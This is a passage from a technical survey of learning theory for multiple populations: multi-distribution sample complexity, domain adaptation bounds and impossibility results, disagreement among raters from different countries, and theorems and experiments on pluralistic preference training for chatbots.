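If the smallest sample limits the guarantee, the company can buy more labels where it needs them. Multi-distribution learning studies how many labels this takes in total. The learner may ask for labelled examples from any source at any time, and must return a predictor ĥ with

max over i of L(D_i, ĥ) ≤ min over h in H of max over i of L(D_i, h) + ε

where ε is now the allowed excess error. A learner who fixes the budgets in advance needs enough labels to learn each source on its own, which is about d/ε² per source and kd/ε² in all. For ten sources, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, that is 4 million labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. Sampling on demand needs about (d + k)/ε², or 0.4 million.

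The saving is possible because, as with the choice of training weights in the last section, testing a finished predictor takes a number of labels that doesn't depend on d. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017), in *Collaborative PAC Learning*, exploit this in the easiest case, where some predictor in H makes no errors on any source:

1. Pool equal shares of data from all the sources and train a predictor with an average error of at most ε/4. At least half of the sources must then have an error of at most ε/2, or the average would be higher.
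2. Test the predictor on about 1/ε fresh examples from each source, up to logarithms, to find out which sources these are.
3. Give those sources this predictor, set them aside, and repeat with the rest.

Ten sources take at most four rounds. Each round costs about d/ε labels for training and k/ε for testing, whereas fixed budgets cost dk/ε.

This procedure gives different sources different predictors, so it does not help when posts come from an unknown mixture. To get a single predictor, Blum and colleagues train a series of predictors, at least 60% of which do well on any given source, and take a majority vote. When the vote is wrong about a post, at least half of the series is wrong. At most 40% of the series does badly on that post's source, so at least one in six of the good predictors must also be wrong. The vote's error is therefore at most six times that of a good predictor, and the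 learner can keep it within ε by training for an error of ε/6.

When no predictor is perfect, Haghtalab and colleagues return to the game between learner and opponent. The learner's step needs one example from the current mixture. The opponent's step compares the sources' losses, so it needs one example from every source, regardless of the size of the learner's class. For a finite class, the total is about (log|H| + k log k)/ε² examples. For classes of finite VC dimension, a gap remained between the upper and lower bounds, and Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao's *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023) posed closing it as an open problem. Two papers settled the question that December. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023), by Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, matches the lower bound up to logarithms. Peng's *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*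 (2023) comes within a factor that grows more slowly than any power of k/ε.

| Result | Labels needed | For k = 10, d = 1,000, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budgets | kd/ε² | 4 million |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | (d + k)/ε² + dk/ε | 0.6 million |
| Awasthi and colleagues | d/ε⁴ + k/ε² | 160 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | (d + k)/ε² | 0.4 million |

In the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, the opponent multiplies each source's weight by exp(η × loss) after every round, with a small η, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The learner keeps its old examples and draws new ones only when some source's weight has at least doubled since the last draw. The number of labels from source i is therefore roughly (d + k)/ε² times the highest weight that source has had. If all the weight moved from one source to the next, each of these maxima would be 1 and the reduction in labels would disappear.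 The main part of the proof shows that the weights change too slowly for many sources to take a large weight in turn before the game ends, and that the maxima add up to no more than a logarithmic factor.

The figures in the table show how the number of labels needed grows, not how many to collect. With the constants in the published algorithm, this example requires at least 2.7 × 10^14 labels. Fixed budgets have much smaller proven constants, and by the one-population bound, 8.4 million labels per source, or 84 million in total, are enough. A company that wants a proven guarantee at this scale should use fixed budgets. The practical lesson of the theory is to test early and use the remaining labels on the sources where the model does badly.

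The lower rate also requires a randomised predictor, which picks one of the game's many predictors at random for each post. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the learner must return one fixed predictor from H, some problems need on the order of dk/ε² labels.

Sampling on demand requires going back to the raters repeatedly, at least log(k)/ε² times in earlier algorithms for the general case, or about 900 times in the example. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, reduce the number of rounds to about √k, ignoring logarithmic factors, without using more labels. If a perfect predictor exists, three rounds are enough to reduce the number of labels needed from dk/ε to about d√k/ε. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, let the learner also choose which inputs to have labelled, and improve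 the known bounds for that case.

In *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) study label noise. They assume that one predictor in H is the best possible on every source, but that each label is wrong with some probability below one half. On a single source, learning then takes about d/ε labels, almost as few as without noise. With k sources, they prove that it takes at least on the order of d/ε + k/ε² labels when d is larger than 1/ε, rather than the (d + k)/ε one might hope for. The second term is larger because noise makes it harder to test a predictor on each source. With 25% noise, the learner has to tell an error rate of 25% from one of 30%, which takes on the order of 1/ε² labels per source. In the running example, this testing adds 4,000 labels to the 20,000 for learning.

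### When one noisy source decides the answer

The main objection to worst-source training is that a source can have a high loss because its labels are noisy, not because the predictor fits it poorly. If raters in one country are so inconsistent that no classifier has less than 30% error there, that country will usually be the worst source. Training then focuses on tiny reductions in that country's error, and changes in other countries' losses don't affect the objective until one of them is as high.

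A common reply is to minimise regret, which is each source's excess over the loss of its own best predictor:

min over h in H of max over i of [ L(D_i, h) − min over h′ in H of L(D_i, h′) ]

In the example with one post, the second source's labels are coin tosses. Its loss can never be below 0.69, while the first source's best loss is zero. The three objectives choose three different predictors:

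| Training minimises | p | Loss, first source | Loss, second source | Regret, first source | Regret, second source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Worst loss | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Worst regret | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The predictor that minimises the worst loss is useless on the first source, even though that source can be predicted perfectly. Minimising the worst regret instead keeps most of the information about the first source, but increases the loss on the second by 0.22.

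If a predictor's regret is at most r on every source, then its loss on any mixture of the sources is within r of the lowest loss in H on that mixture. This holds because no predictor in H can have a lower loss on the mixture than the weighted average of the sources' lowest losses.

But a model with low regret can still have high loss. Users in the second country still get bad predictions, and if a wrong verdict harms them, the reason for it may not matter much. Regret is also hard to estimate, because the lowest possible loss for a country with 1,000 labels is uncertain by many points. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that competing with each source's unknown lowest error can require on the order of k√d/ε labels in addition to the label requirements above, or about 6,300 more in the running example.

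### Robust averages of the sources' predictors

*Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Bühlmann and Guo, 2023) proposes a third objective, for predicting a number such as a severity score. The learner has labelled data from each source and unlabelled inputs from the target. Sources may differ in their inputs and in f_i(x), the average label source i gives to input x. At each input x, the target's label distribution is a mixture of the sources' label distributions, with unknown weights q that do not depend on x.

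The objective is the squared error that a predictor h saves compared with always predicting zero:

average of Y² − (Y − h(X))²

Label noise adds the same amount to both squares, so it cancels. If the predictor class is convex and contains every f_i, the predictor with the best worst-case saving is a weighted average Σ_i q_i f_i, whose weights minimise the average of (Σ_i q_i f_i(x))² over the target's inputs. The learner can therefore train any kind of model on each source and then find q by solving a small quadratic program.

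Under this formula, the method predicts the value closest to zero in the range between the sources' average labels. Suppose the first source gives every input the label 1, and the second gives labels with mean 3 and variance 4. Minimising the worst squared error leads to a prediction of 3, because the noisy source dominates. Minimising the worst regret gives 2, and the method of Wang and colleagues gives 1. If the averages were −1 and 3, their method would predict 0. Staying close to zero is sensible caution when zero means that a treatment has no effect. For severity scores, it makes sense only after subtracting a typical score from every label.

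Regret also removes the noise, but Wang and colleagues show that minimising it becomes NP-hard when the learner restricts q to a general convex set, while their own objective remains easy to optimise. Restricting q is useful because guarding against every q makes the predictions overly conservative. In their simulations and on real data, keeping q close to a good prior guess made the predictions more accurate.

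Constant weights do not suit a target that is a true mixture of populations, for the same reason that fixed averages of existing predictors fail. Zhan, Xiong and colleagues (2025) start from this case in *Domain Adaptation Optimized for Robustness in Mixture Populations*. They want to predict disease risk from genes for people of mixed ancestry, using health records in which some groups are scarce. For example, over 90% of UK Biobank participants are of European descent.

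The method assumes that the target's joint distribution of inputs and labels is approximately a mixture of the sources' joint distributions. The weight of source i at input x is then proportional to λ_i D_i(x), as in the distribution-weighted rule, and the learner can estimate the mixture weights λ from unlabelled target inputs alone. The method also uses information that the final risk model leaves out, such as diagnostic codes, to describe the populations better.

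Because the mixture assumption may fail, a second step optimises the worst case over a set of label distributions around this first estimate. A larger set relies less on the assumption and protects more against departures from it. If a few target labels are available, even noisy ones, the learner can use them to choose the size of the set. The method predicted better than existing ones in simulations and on real data.

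## When populations judge the same case differently

The guarantees for combining predictors assume that raters everywhere would give a post the same label. But the labels that Lee and colleagues collected in five countries show that raters in different countries disagree about which posts are offensive. When raters disagree, no single classifier can agree with all of them, whatever data it learns from.

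### The least error a single predictor can have

Suppose two populations rate the same inputs, with distribution D, and disagree on a share p of them. On each disputed post, a classifier h agrees with at most one population, so it makes an error by the standards of the other. Averaged over all posts,

L(D, h, f_1) + L(D, h, f_2) ≥ p

The larger of the two errors is therefore at least p/2. If the populations disagree on 20% of cases, any single predictor is wrong on at least 10% of cases for one of them. For Singapore and South Africa, which differed on 26% of posts, the minimum is 13%.

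More data or a richer predictor class cannot lower this limit. Randomising doesn't help either, because a classifier that rejects a disputed post with probability q is wrong with probability 1 − q for one population and q for the other. A predictor that outputs scores can choose a value between the two correct ones, but if those differ by g, its squared error on that post is still at least g²/4 for one of the populations.

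With more populations, a classifier makes an error for at least one of them on every post without a unanimous verdict. In Lee and colleagues' data, all five countries agreed on 56.2% of posts, so any classifier's error rates for the five countries, measured across all posts, add up to at least 43.8%, an average of about 8.8% per country.

The limit is lower when the input distributions differ, because a disputed post x then has to add only the smaller of D_1(x) and D_2(x) to the sum of the errors. If a football chant circulates in the first country and never in the second, the classifier can follow the first country's verdict without adding to the error in either country.

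### Why the distribution-weighted rule does not help

When all the populations rate the same inputs, the frequencies in the distribution-weighted rule cancel, and the rule becomes the fixed average Σ_i z_i h_i(x). The input no longer helps identify which population's judgment applies.

Suppose each predictor reproduces its own population's verdicts perfectly, so ε = 0. If the populations shared one labelling function, the rule would have no loss on any mixture. If two populations disagree on a share p of posts, the rule's absolute loss is (1 − z_1)p on the first and z_1 p on the second. Equal weights give p/2 on both, and no single predictor can get below p/2 on both. The proof of the earlier guarantee fails here because it measures every predictor's loss against the same f.

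The company could restore the guarantee by adding the judge's country to the input. The sources would then have no inputs in common, so the rule would always pick the right predictor. A source classifier that recognises where a post was written could not replace this input, because a post written in South Africa may have readers in Singapore.

One theorem of Hoffman and colleagues seems to contradict the limit, but its rule can produce label probabilities that add up to more than 1. The rule, their first for label probabilities, weights predictor i by the frequency of the pair (x, y) in source i, and its loss is at most ε + δ on every mixture, even if the sources label differently. Suppose the first population always rejects a certain post and the second always accepts it. For "reject", all the weight goes to the first predictor, which gives that label probability 1. For "accept", all the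 weight goes to the second, which also gives its label probability 1. The loss is zero, but the probabilities add up to 2. Dividing by their sum gives each label a probability of 1/2 and a cross-entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. If k populations each always choose a different label, the loss after normalizing is log k, the same as for a fixed average.

### Bounds that allow some disagreement

If the disagreement is small, a guarantee survives with an extra term. In Theorem 16 of their 2009 paper, Mansour and colleagues give each source its own labelling function f_i and assume that predictor h_i has a loss of at most ε against it. They also assume that L(D_T, f_i, f) ≤ δ for every source, where f is the target's labelling function. (This δ is a measure of disagreement, not a confidence level.) If the loss obeys the triangle inequality and is convex in both arguments, then for any mixture weights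 λ

L(D_T, h_λ, f) ≤ [ d_ρ(D_T ‖ D_λ) ε ]^s M^(1−s) + kδ

The first term is the earlier bound for targets that are not mixtures. To get the second, write w_i(x) for the weight of source i at input x, and combine the labelling functions in the same way as the predictors, as f_λ(x) = Σ_i w_i(x) f_i(x). By the triangle inequality,

L(D_T, h_λ, f) ≤ L(D_T, h_λ, f_λ) + L(D_T, f_λ, f)

The earlier proof covers the first loss on the right, with each predictor now measured against its own f_i. For the second, convexity gives

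L(D_T, f_λ, f) ≤ Σ_i Σ_x D_T(x) w_i(x) L(f_i(x), f(x)) ≤ Σ_i L(D_T, f_i, f) ≤ kδ

where the middle step holds because no weight exceeds 1.

Suppose the fourth country's posts are a mixture of the other three countries' posts, and each of the three disagrees with it on 4% of them. With ε = 5%, the limit at order infinity is 5% + 12% = 17%. If all the countries have the same distribution of posts, the weights are constants that sum to 1, so the extra term is only δ and the limit is 9%. The factor k is necessary in other cases. Suppose three jokes each make up 4% of the fourth country's posts, and raters there reject all three. Each joke circulates in only one source country, where raters allow it. For each joke, the rule follows that country and wrongly allows the joke, which alone gives it an error of 12%.

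The condition on δ concerns only the target's posts. Raters in a source country may judge football chants very differently from raters in the fourth country, but this doesn't affect δ if the fourth country has no chants. Estimating δ requires some verdicts from the target, as the next section explains. Squared loss obeys the triangle inequality only up to a factor of 2, so Theorem 17 doubles both terms of the bound for it.

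Populations can also differ by degree. Perhaps 20% of a source's raters reject a certain post and 30% of the target's raters do. Hoffman and colleagues handle this by comparing the label probabilities D_T(·|x) and D_i(·|x) for each post and replacing ε with

ε_T = max over i of [ Σ_x D_i(x) d_ρ(D_T(·|x) ‖ D_i(·|x))^(ρ−1) ]^(1/ρ) ε^s M^(1−s)

If the target's input distribution is a mixture of the sources' input distributions, some z gives a loss of at most ε_T plus an arbitrarily small amount. This z may depend on the target's labels, because the proof attaches the target's label probabilities to the sources' posts and then applies the fixed-point argument.

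At order infinity, ε_T is ε times the largest ratio of a label's probability in the target to its probability in a source. In the example, that ratio is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. A predictor that outputs 0.2 for the post has a squared loss of 0.16 in the source and 0.22 in the target, just under the limit of 1.5 × 0.16 = 0.24. But if no source rater rejects a post and some target raters do, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee at any order. The bound therefore suits gradual differences of opinion, while Theorem 16 also covers outright reversals, such as the sarcastic joke about an accent.

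### Whose labels to pool

With labelled posts from several populations, the company can choose whose verdicts to train on. *Learning from Multiple Sources* (Crammer, Kearns and Wortman, 2008) studies this choice. Its motivating example is a service that learns which websites each user finds interesting, and can also use feedback from users with similar tastes. In the paper's simplest result, all K populations rate the same kinds of inputs and differ only in their verdicts.

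Order the populations by p_i, the share of inputs on which population i disagrees with the target. The target itself comes first, with p_1 = 0. Pool the labels of the first k populations, n in all with n_i from population i, and let ĥ be the predictor with the lowest error on the pool. Theorem 6 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every k at once

L(D, ĥ, f_1) ≤ min over h in H of L(D, h, f_1) + 2 Σ_i (n_i/n) p_i + √( 32 (d log(2en/d) + log(8K/δ)) / n )

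where δ is a confidence level again. The proof follows the same steps as the bounds for weighted training by Ben-David and colleagues. Here a predictor's error against population i's labels is within p_i of its target error, and using this twice gives the factor of 2.

The pooling rule chooses the k that gives the lowest sum of the last two terms. Suppose the VC dimension is 5 and the confidence level is 95%. The target has 20,000 labels. A second population has 200,000 labels and disagrees with the target on 5% of inputs, and a third has 1,000,000 and disagrees with the target on 20%.

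| Populations pooled | Labels | Disagreement term | Sampling term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 20,000 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two | 220,000 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Three | 1,220,000 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.39 |

Pooling two populations and leaving out the third is best, because the third would supply 82% of the pooled labels and a classifier trained on all three would mostly reproduce that population's verdicts.

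If a distant population's labels are worth adding, so are those of any closer one, which means we don't need to check combinations that skip a closer population. In an illustration with 100 classifiers scattered over a square, most of the data belonged to classifiers near one point. Learning those classifiers required labels from only a few close neighbours, while learning classifiers in sparse regions required labels from distant ones.

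The recommendation depends on the constants, as does the threshold for ignoring source data. The one-population bound from the first section has smaller constants. If we build the same kind of bound from it, we get about 0.09 for the target's labels alone and 0.12 for two populations, so the company shouldn't pool at all. Testing on held-out target labels is a safer way to decide. The p_i are easier to estimate. If two populations rate the same 1,000 posts and disagree on 5%, the standard error of the disagreement rate is 0.7 percentage points.

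### Choosing whose judgment counts

All of these bounds take the target's labelling function as given. When one classifier serves several populations, somebody has to decide whose verdicts define an error and how much each population's errors count, because neither can be derived from a theorem.

Suppose population A makes up 80% of a site's users and population B 20%, and they disagree on 20% of posts. If the predictors are otherwise perfect, the main options have these error rates:

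| Approach | Error for A | Error for B | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority of users | 0% | 20% | 4% |
| Stated weights of 40 for A and 60 for B | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Minimise the error of the worst-served group | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Draw the verdict at random, by population share | 4% | 16% | 6.4% |
| Separate predictions for A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Following the majority gives the lowest average error of any single classifier and weights every user's view equally. But B loses every dispute, however strongly its members feel. The company may also count the wrong people, since the raters it can hire most easily may not resemble its users.

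If the company states how much weight it gives each population, others can criticise the choice. Weighting also lets it give extra influence to people with a special stake, such as the group that a post is about. But any particular weights are hard to defend. With two populations and accept-or-reject verdicts, the population with the larger weight always decides the result, so 51 to 49 has the same effect as 100 to 0. Small differences in weight can change the result when there are many populations or when the output is a score.

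Protecting the worst-served group means that no population, however small, bears more than half of the errors in a two-way dispute. Supporters want this because a minority can never outvote a majority. But here it raises the average error from 4% to 10%, and the average would still be 10% if B were 1% of users. As with worst-group training in general, a group with inconsistent raters can also determine the result.

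Making separate predictions for each population avoids the limit. This works if the site can tell which population a reader belongs to and can hide a post in one country while showing it in another. It cannot settle a question that has one outcome for everybody, such as whether to close an account. Somebody must also decide which populations to recognise, and small ones may have too few labels. Critics who consider a group's verdicts prejudiced may also object to serving them to that group.

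Some methods avoid committing to a single option. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe a family of power means that runs from the average over groups to the worst-served group. Choosing a point in this family is hard, so they also compute a small portfolio of policies that covers a wide range of choices, and let people choose among them. A third method learns a collection of reward functions, in which the share that scores one answer above another matches the share of raters who prefer that answer. Sampling from this collection corresponds to the random row in the table.

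### Theorems about preference training

Developers of chatbots face the same choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the answer they prefer from each pair, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training moves the chatbot towards answers with a high predicted reward. Developers usually fit one reward model to everybody's choices, and several theorems describe what it learns when people disagree.

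Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that, with unlimited data, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, an answer's average chance of being preferred to the other answers. Borda count ignores how much people care. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are too wealthy to need information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. If the information is worth 10 units to 20% of users and −1 unit to the rest, who find it annoying, including it gains 1.2 units per user on average. But 80% of raters prefer the answer without it, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

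The same paper proves that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The Borda count ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context is just random noise of the same kind for every answer. Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as it does voters.

In that model, each rater always picks the answer they prefer, by however small a margin. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume instead that choices are noisy. A person with utilities u(a) and u(b), both between 0 and 1, picks a with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(u(a) − u(b)))), so strong preferences show up as more consistent choices. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst case over populations.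 If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

as the number of possible answers grows. For β = 5 this is 2.5.

The proof constructs a population in which, for β = 5, 9.2% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.04. The minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one, and every answer wins half of its comparisons against every other. The special answer has an average utility of 0.092 and the others 0.036, but a learner who sees only the comparisons cannot tell which answer is the special one.

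Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a distribution over answers that no other distribution beats in more than half of comparisons. RLHF does worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with β when training must keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour. A single reward model can't fit all the comparisons of a divided population, so its estimates are worse for pairs that raters seldom saw. If the original chatbot mostly produces the answers in those pairs, RLHF chooses between them using bad estimates.

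These results use average utility as the benchmark, measured on a scale that is comparable between people. Every person counts equally, which is already one answer to the question of weights. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses each group's own best policy as the benchmark. Its Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on how far a chatbot trained on one pooled reward falls short of that policy. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters falls.

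Learning separate answers for each group is easy if nobody belongs to two groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, allow overlapping groups, such as women, parents and people over 50. Training a policy for every combination of K groups could mean 2^K learning problems. Their algorithm instead keeps one distribution over answers per group and gives each user a weighted blend of their groups' distributions. With one comparison per user and enough data, it matches the optimal distortion for every group at once. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users. If the members of a group share a favourite answer that the policy is free to choose, the group's distortion approaches 1.

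### Experiments with raters and simulated raters

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) provides the most direct evidence on feedback from different social groups. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on five scales, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings in all. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they are probably differences in the odds of a higher rating.

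Members of the same group also often disagreed with each other. Within each group, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44. Treating "women" or "conservatives" as a population with a single labelling function is therefore a rough approximation.

The researchers then trained seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Training on women's ratings gave a toxicity score 3.5 percentage points lower than training on men's. For emotional awareness, liberal feedback gave a score 4.9 points higher than conservative feedback, and White feedback 4.6 points higher than Black feedback. How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. Compared with no training, keeping every individual rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158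 and using only unanimous cases by 0.039. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, despite producing fewer training examples, which suggests that the size of a disagreement is useful information that a majority vote discards.

GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' outputs. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it applies a single standard of toxicity to everyone. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but not whether women are happier with the model trained on women's ratings.

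Siththaranjan and colleagues tested hidden context on a public dataset in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, so the hidden context was the instruction rather than the population. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to get around safety training. A model trained on the helpfulness labels did so 52% of the time, one trained on the harmlessness labels 4%, and one trained on both 25%.

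They also trained reward models that predict a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single value. In one version, the answer itself explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the mixture. A drop like this can alert a developer that the labels mix different standards, even if nobody recorded who gave which label. In another version, ranking answers by the low end of the predicted range cut the preference for harmful answers from 32% to 13% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness.

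Chakraborty and colleagues varied the sizes of two groups with different preferences. GPT-4 played the raters, so the results concern simulated people. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices:

| Ratio of group sizes | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
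| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the smaller group's loss came as soon as the groups were unequal, which fits the switch-like effect of weights.

Their remedy is to sort users into clusters, learn one reward model per cluster, and train the chatbot for the worst-served cluster. By the smaller group's standards, the resulting chatbot beat the original model in 56% to 60% of comparisons. A chatbot trained on a single reward model did so in 45% to 46% when the larger group outnumbered the smaller 10 to 1. The larger group was no worse off with the clustered method. However, the clusters came from evenly split users, so it is fairer to compare the method with a single reward model trained on an even split. The gain is then 2 to 8 percentage points, and with only 50 test instructions, most of that could be chance. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, one group wanted positive film reviews and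 the other wanted short ones. A review can be both, so satisfying both groups is little evidence that the method can handle real conflicts.

Brodkey and colleagues took real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, used them to simulate one comparison per person, and tested each method on people left out of training. All methods had to keep their choices fairly close to random. For the worst-served of six overlapping groups, distortion (lower is better) was 1.08 with the group-based method, 1.12 when picking a coffee at random, and 1.28 with NLHF. Learning one policy for everyone raised average satisfaction but left several groups worse off than no learning.

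Those test subjects were new people from groups that the algorithm had already been trained on. The company's fourth country poses a harder test, because its population supplied no training labels. Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023), in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning*, come close to this test with four collections of tweets and news articles, in which different sets of annotators marked moral themes such as harm or loyalty. They tested classifiers on collections whose labels they left out of training, and improved on earlier methods on many of them. But their method only makes the classifier encode texts from different collections similarly and corrects for how often each theme occurs. It cannot represent two groups of annotators who read the same tweet differently. In the largest collection of tweets, the correct label is a majority vote, and the researchers dropped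 tweets without a majority, so the test excluded the most disputed cases.

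## When no guarantee is possible, and testing with target labels

Each guarantee in the previous sections depends on a condition, such as a small joint error or a shared labelling function, that the company cannot check without verdicts from the fourth country. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do without such conditions, however many unrated posts from the target it is given.

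They examine three assumptions about one source and one target: the input distributions are close in HΔH-divergence, the joint error J is small, and covariate shift holds, meaning that the same labeling rule applies to both.

| Assumptions | Enough for a guarantee? |
|---|---|
| Close inputs and small joint error | Yes, by the one-source bound |
| Close inputs and covariate shift | No |
| Small joint error and covariate shift | No |

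The negative results hold for every learner, however many source labels and unlabelled target inputs it has. For each pair of assumptions that fails, there are source and target input distributions for which some labelling function satisfies both assumptions, yet the learner is wrong on at least half of the target with probability at least 1/2. Assuming covariate shift therefore doesn't help in the worst case, since it cannot replace either of the other two assumptions and is redundant when both hold.

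### Two targets that look the same

The earlier example of 2,000 points on a line that alternate between source and target, with single cut-offs as predictors, shows why close inputs and covariate shift are not enough. Every source point has label 0. The target points all have label 0 in world A and label 1 in world B.

As before, the divergence is tiny and covariate shift holds in both worlds, because the populations share no points. The learner receives labelled source points and unlabelled target points, which look the same in A and B. Whatever predictor it returns, each target point is an error in exactly one of the two worlds, so the two error rates add up to 100%. For every possible sample, the error is therefore at least 50% in A or in B, so in one of the two worlds this happens with probability at least 1/2. For example, a learner that always answers 0 is always right in A and always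 wrong in B. The joint error is zero in A and close to 1 in B, but the learner cannot use its data to tell which world it is in.

The argument satisfies covariate shift trivially, by giving the populations no inputs in common, but it also works if the source contains the target's points with a tiny probability, as long as the learner's sample misses them. Real text is similar. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when there are far more possible inputs than sampled ones, the same input will rarely appear in both samples, and then any labels are consistent with covariate shift.

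A similar pair of worlds shows that a small joint error and covariate shift are not enough. In this example, each classifier accepts posts up to some length and rejects longer ones. Source raters accept the shortest 97% of posts, reject the next 2% and accept the longest 1%. The target contains only different texts, all as long as that last 1%. Its raters accept them all in world A and reject them all in world B. In A, accepting every post gives a joint error of 2%. In B, rejecting every post longer than the source's shortest 97% gives a joint error of 1%. J is therefore small in both worlds, but the learner still cannot tell them apart.

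This example also shows how unreliable reweighting can be. Ordinary training picks the cut-off that rejects the longest 3%, because it has the lower source error. That cut-off is wrong about every target post in A and right about every one in B. Reweighting the source to resemble the target puts nearly all the weight on the longest 1%, so training learns to accept those posts, and the results are reversed.

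### Strong assumptions can still require enormous samples

Stronger assumptions would not necessarily help the company. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) keep covariate shift and add strong assumptions about how the two input distributions relate, and they assume that some predictor in a small class makes no errors on the target. Even then, the number of samples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

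Suppose, for example, that there are a trillion possible posts, all equally common in the source, and raters reject half of them with no learnable pattern. The target contains either only the rejected half or only the accepted half. The class has two predictors, "reject everything" and "accept everything", so one of them is perfect on the target. The divergence is zero, and no post is more than twice as common in the target as in the source.

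The learner can find out which half it faces only if some target post also appears in its labelled source sample. With s labelled source posts and t unlabelled target posts, the expected number of such matches is st divided by a trillion. With 100,000 of each, the expected number is 0.01, so the learner almost certainly has to guess. It takes about a million of each to expect one match.

However, most of the posts can be unlabelled ones from the target. In the example, 1,000 labelled posts and 3 billion unlabelled ones give a 95% chance of at least one match. Ben-David and Urner prove more generally that, in certain settings, the labelled source sample can shrink to the usual size for the class's VC dimension, with unlabelled data making up the rest. One such method, which Redko and colleagues describe, discards every labelled source input that has no target input nearby and trains on the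 rest. It relies on a margin, meaning that nearby target inputs have the same label.

Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018) reach a more optimistic result in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*. They show that any class that is learnable on one population remains learnable under covariate shift with only polynomially more data, provided the two distributions meet certain conditions. One method they analyse is rejection sampling, which keeps each source post with a probability proportional to the ratio of its frequency in the target to its frequency in the source. If no post is more than twice as common in the target, this discards about half of the source data. But the method requires knowing these ratios, and the learner doesn't know them in the example with a trillion posts.

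### Making the populations look alike

Many methods train a neural network to remove the difference in inputs instead of measuring it. One part of the network turns posts into features, and a second part is trained to predict from those features which population a post came from. The first part is trained to make those predictions fail, while a classifier is trained to predict the source labels from the same features. If this succeeds, the source error and the divergence are both small. But *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that the target error can still be as high as 100%.

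In their counterexample, source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is perfect on both. Now let the features be x + 1 for source inputs and x − 1 for target inputs. Both populations are then uniform between 0 and 1, so no test on the features can distinguish them. But label 1 now lies above 1/2 in the source and below 1/2 in the target. Every classifier that uses these features has source and target errors that sum to 1, so one that fits the source perfectly gets the whole target wrong. The transformation reduces the divergence to 0 but raises the joint error from 0 to 1.

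Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for populations with different label frequencies. Let JS_Y be the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label frequencies of the two populations, and JS_Z the same distance between their features. It is 0 for equal distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If JS_Y is at least JS_Z, then

source error + target error ≥ ½ (JS_Y − JS_Z)²

The classifier's outputs depend only on the features, so the output frequencies in the two populations are at most JS_Z apart. Within each population, the frequencies of outputs and of correct labels are at most the square root of the error apart. The triangle inequality then gives

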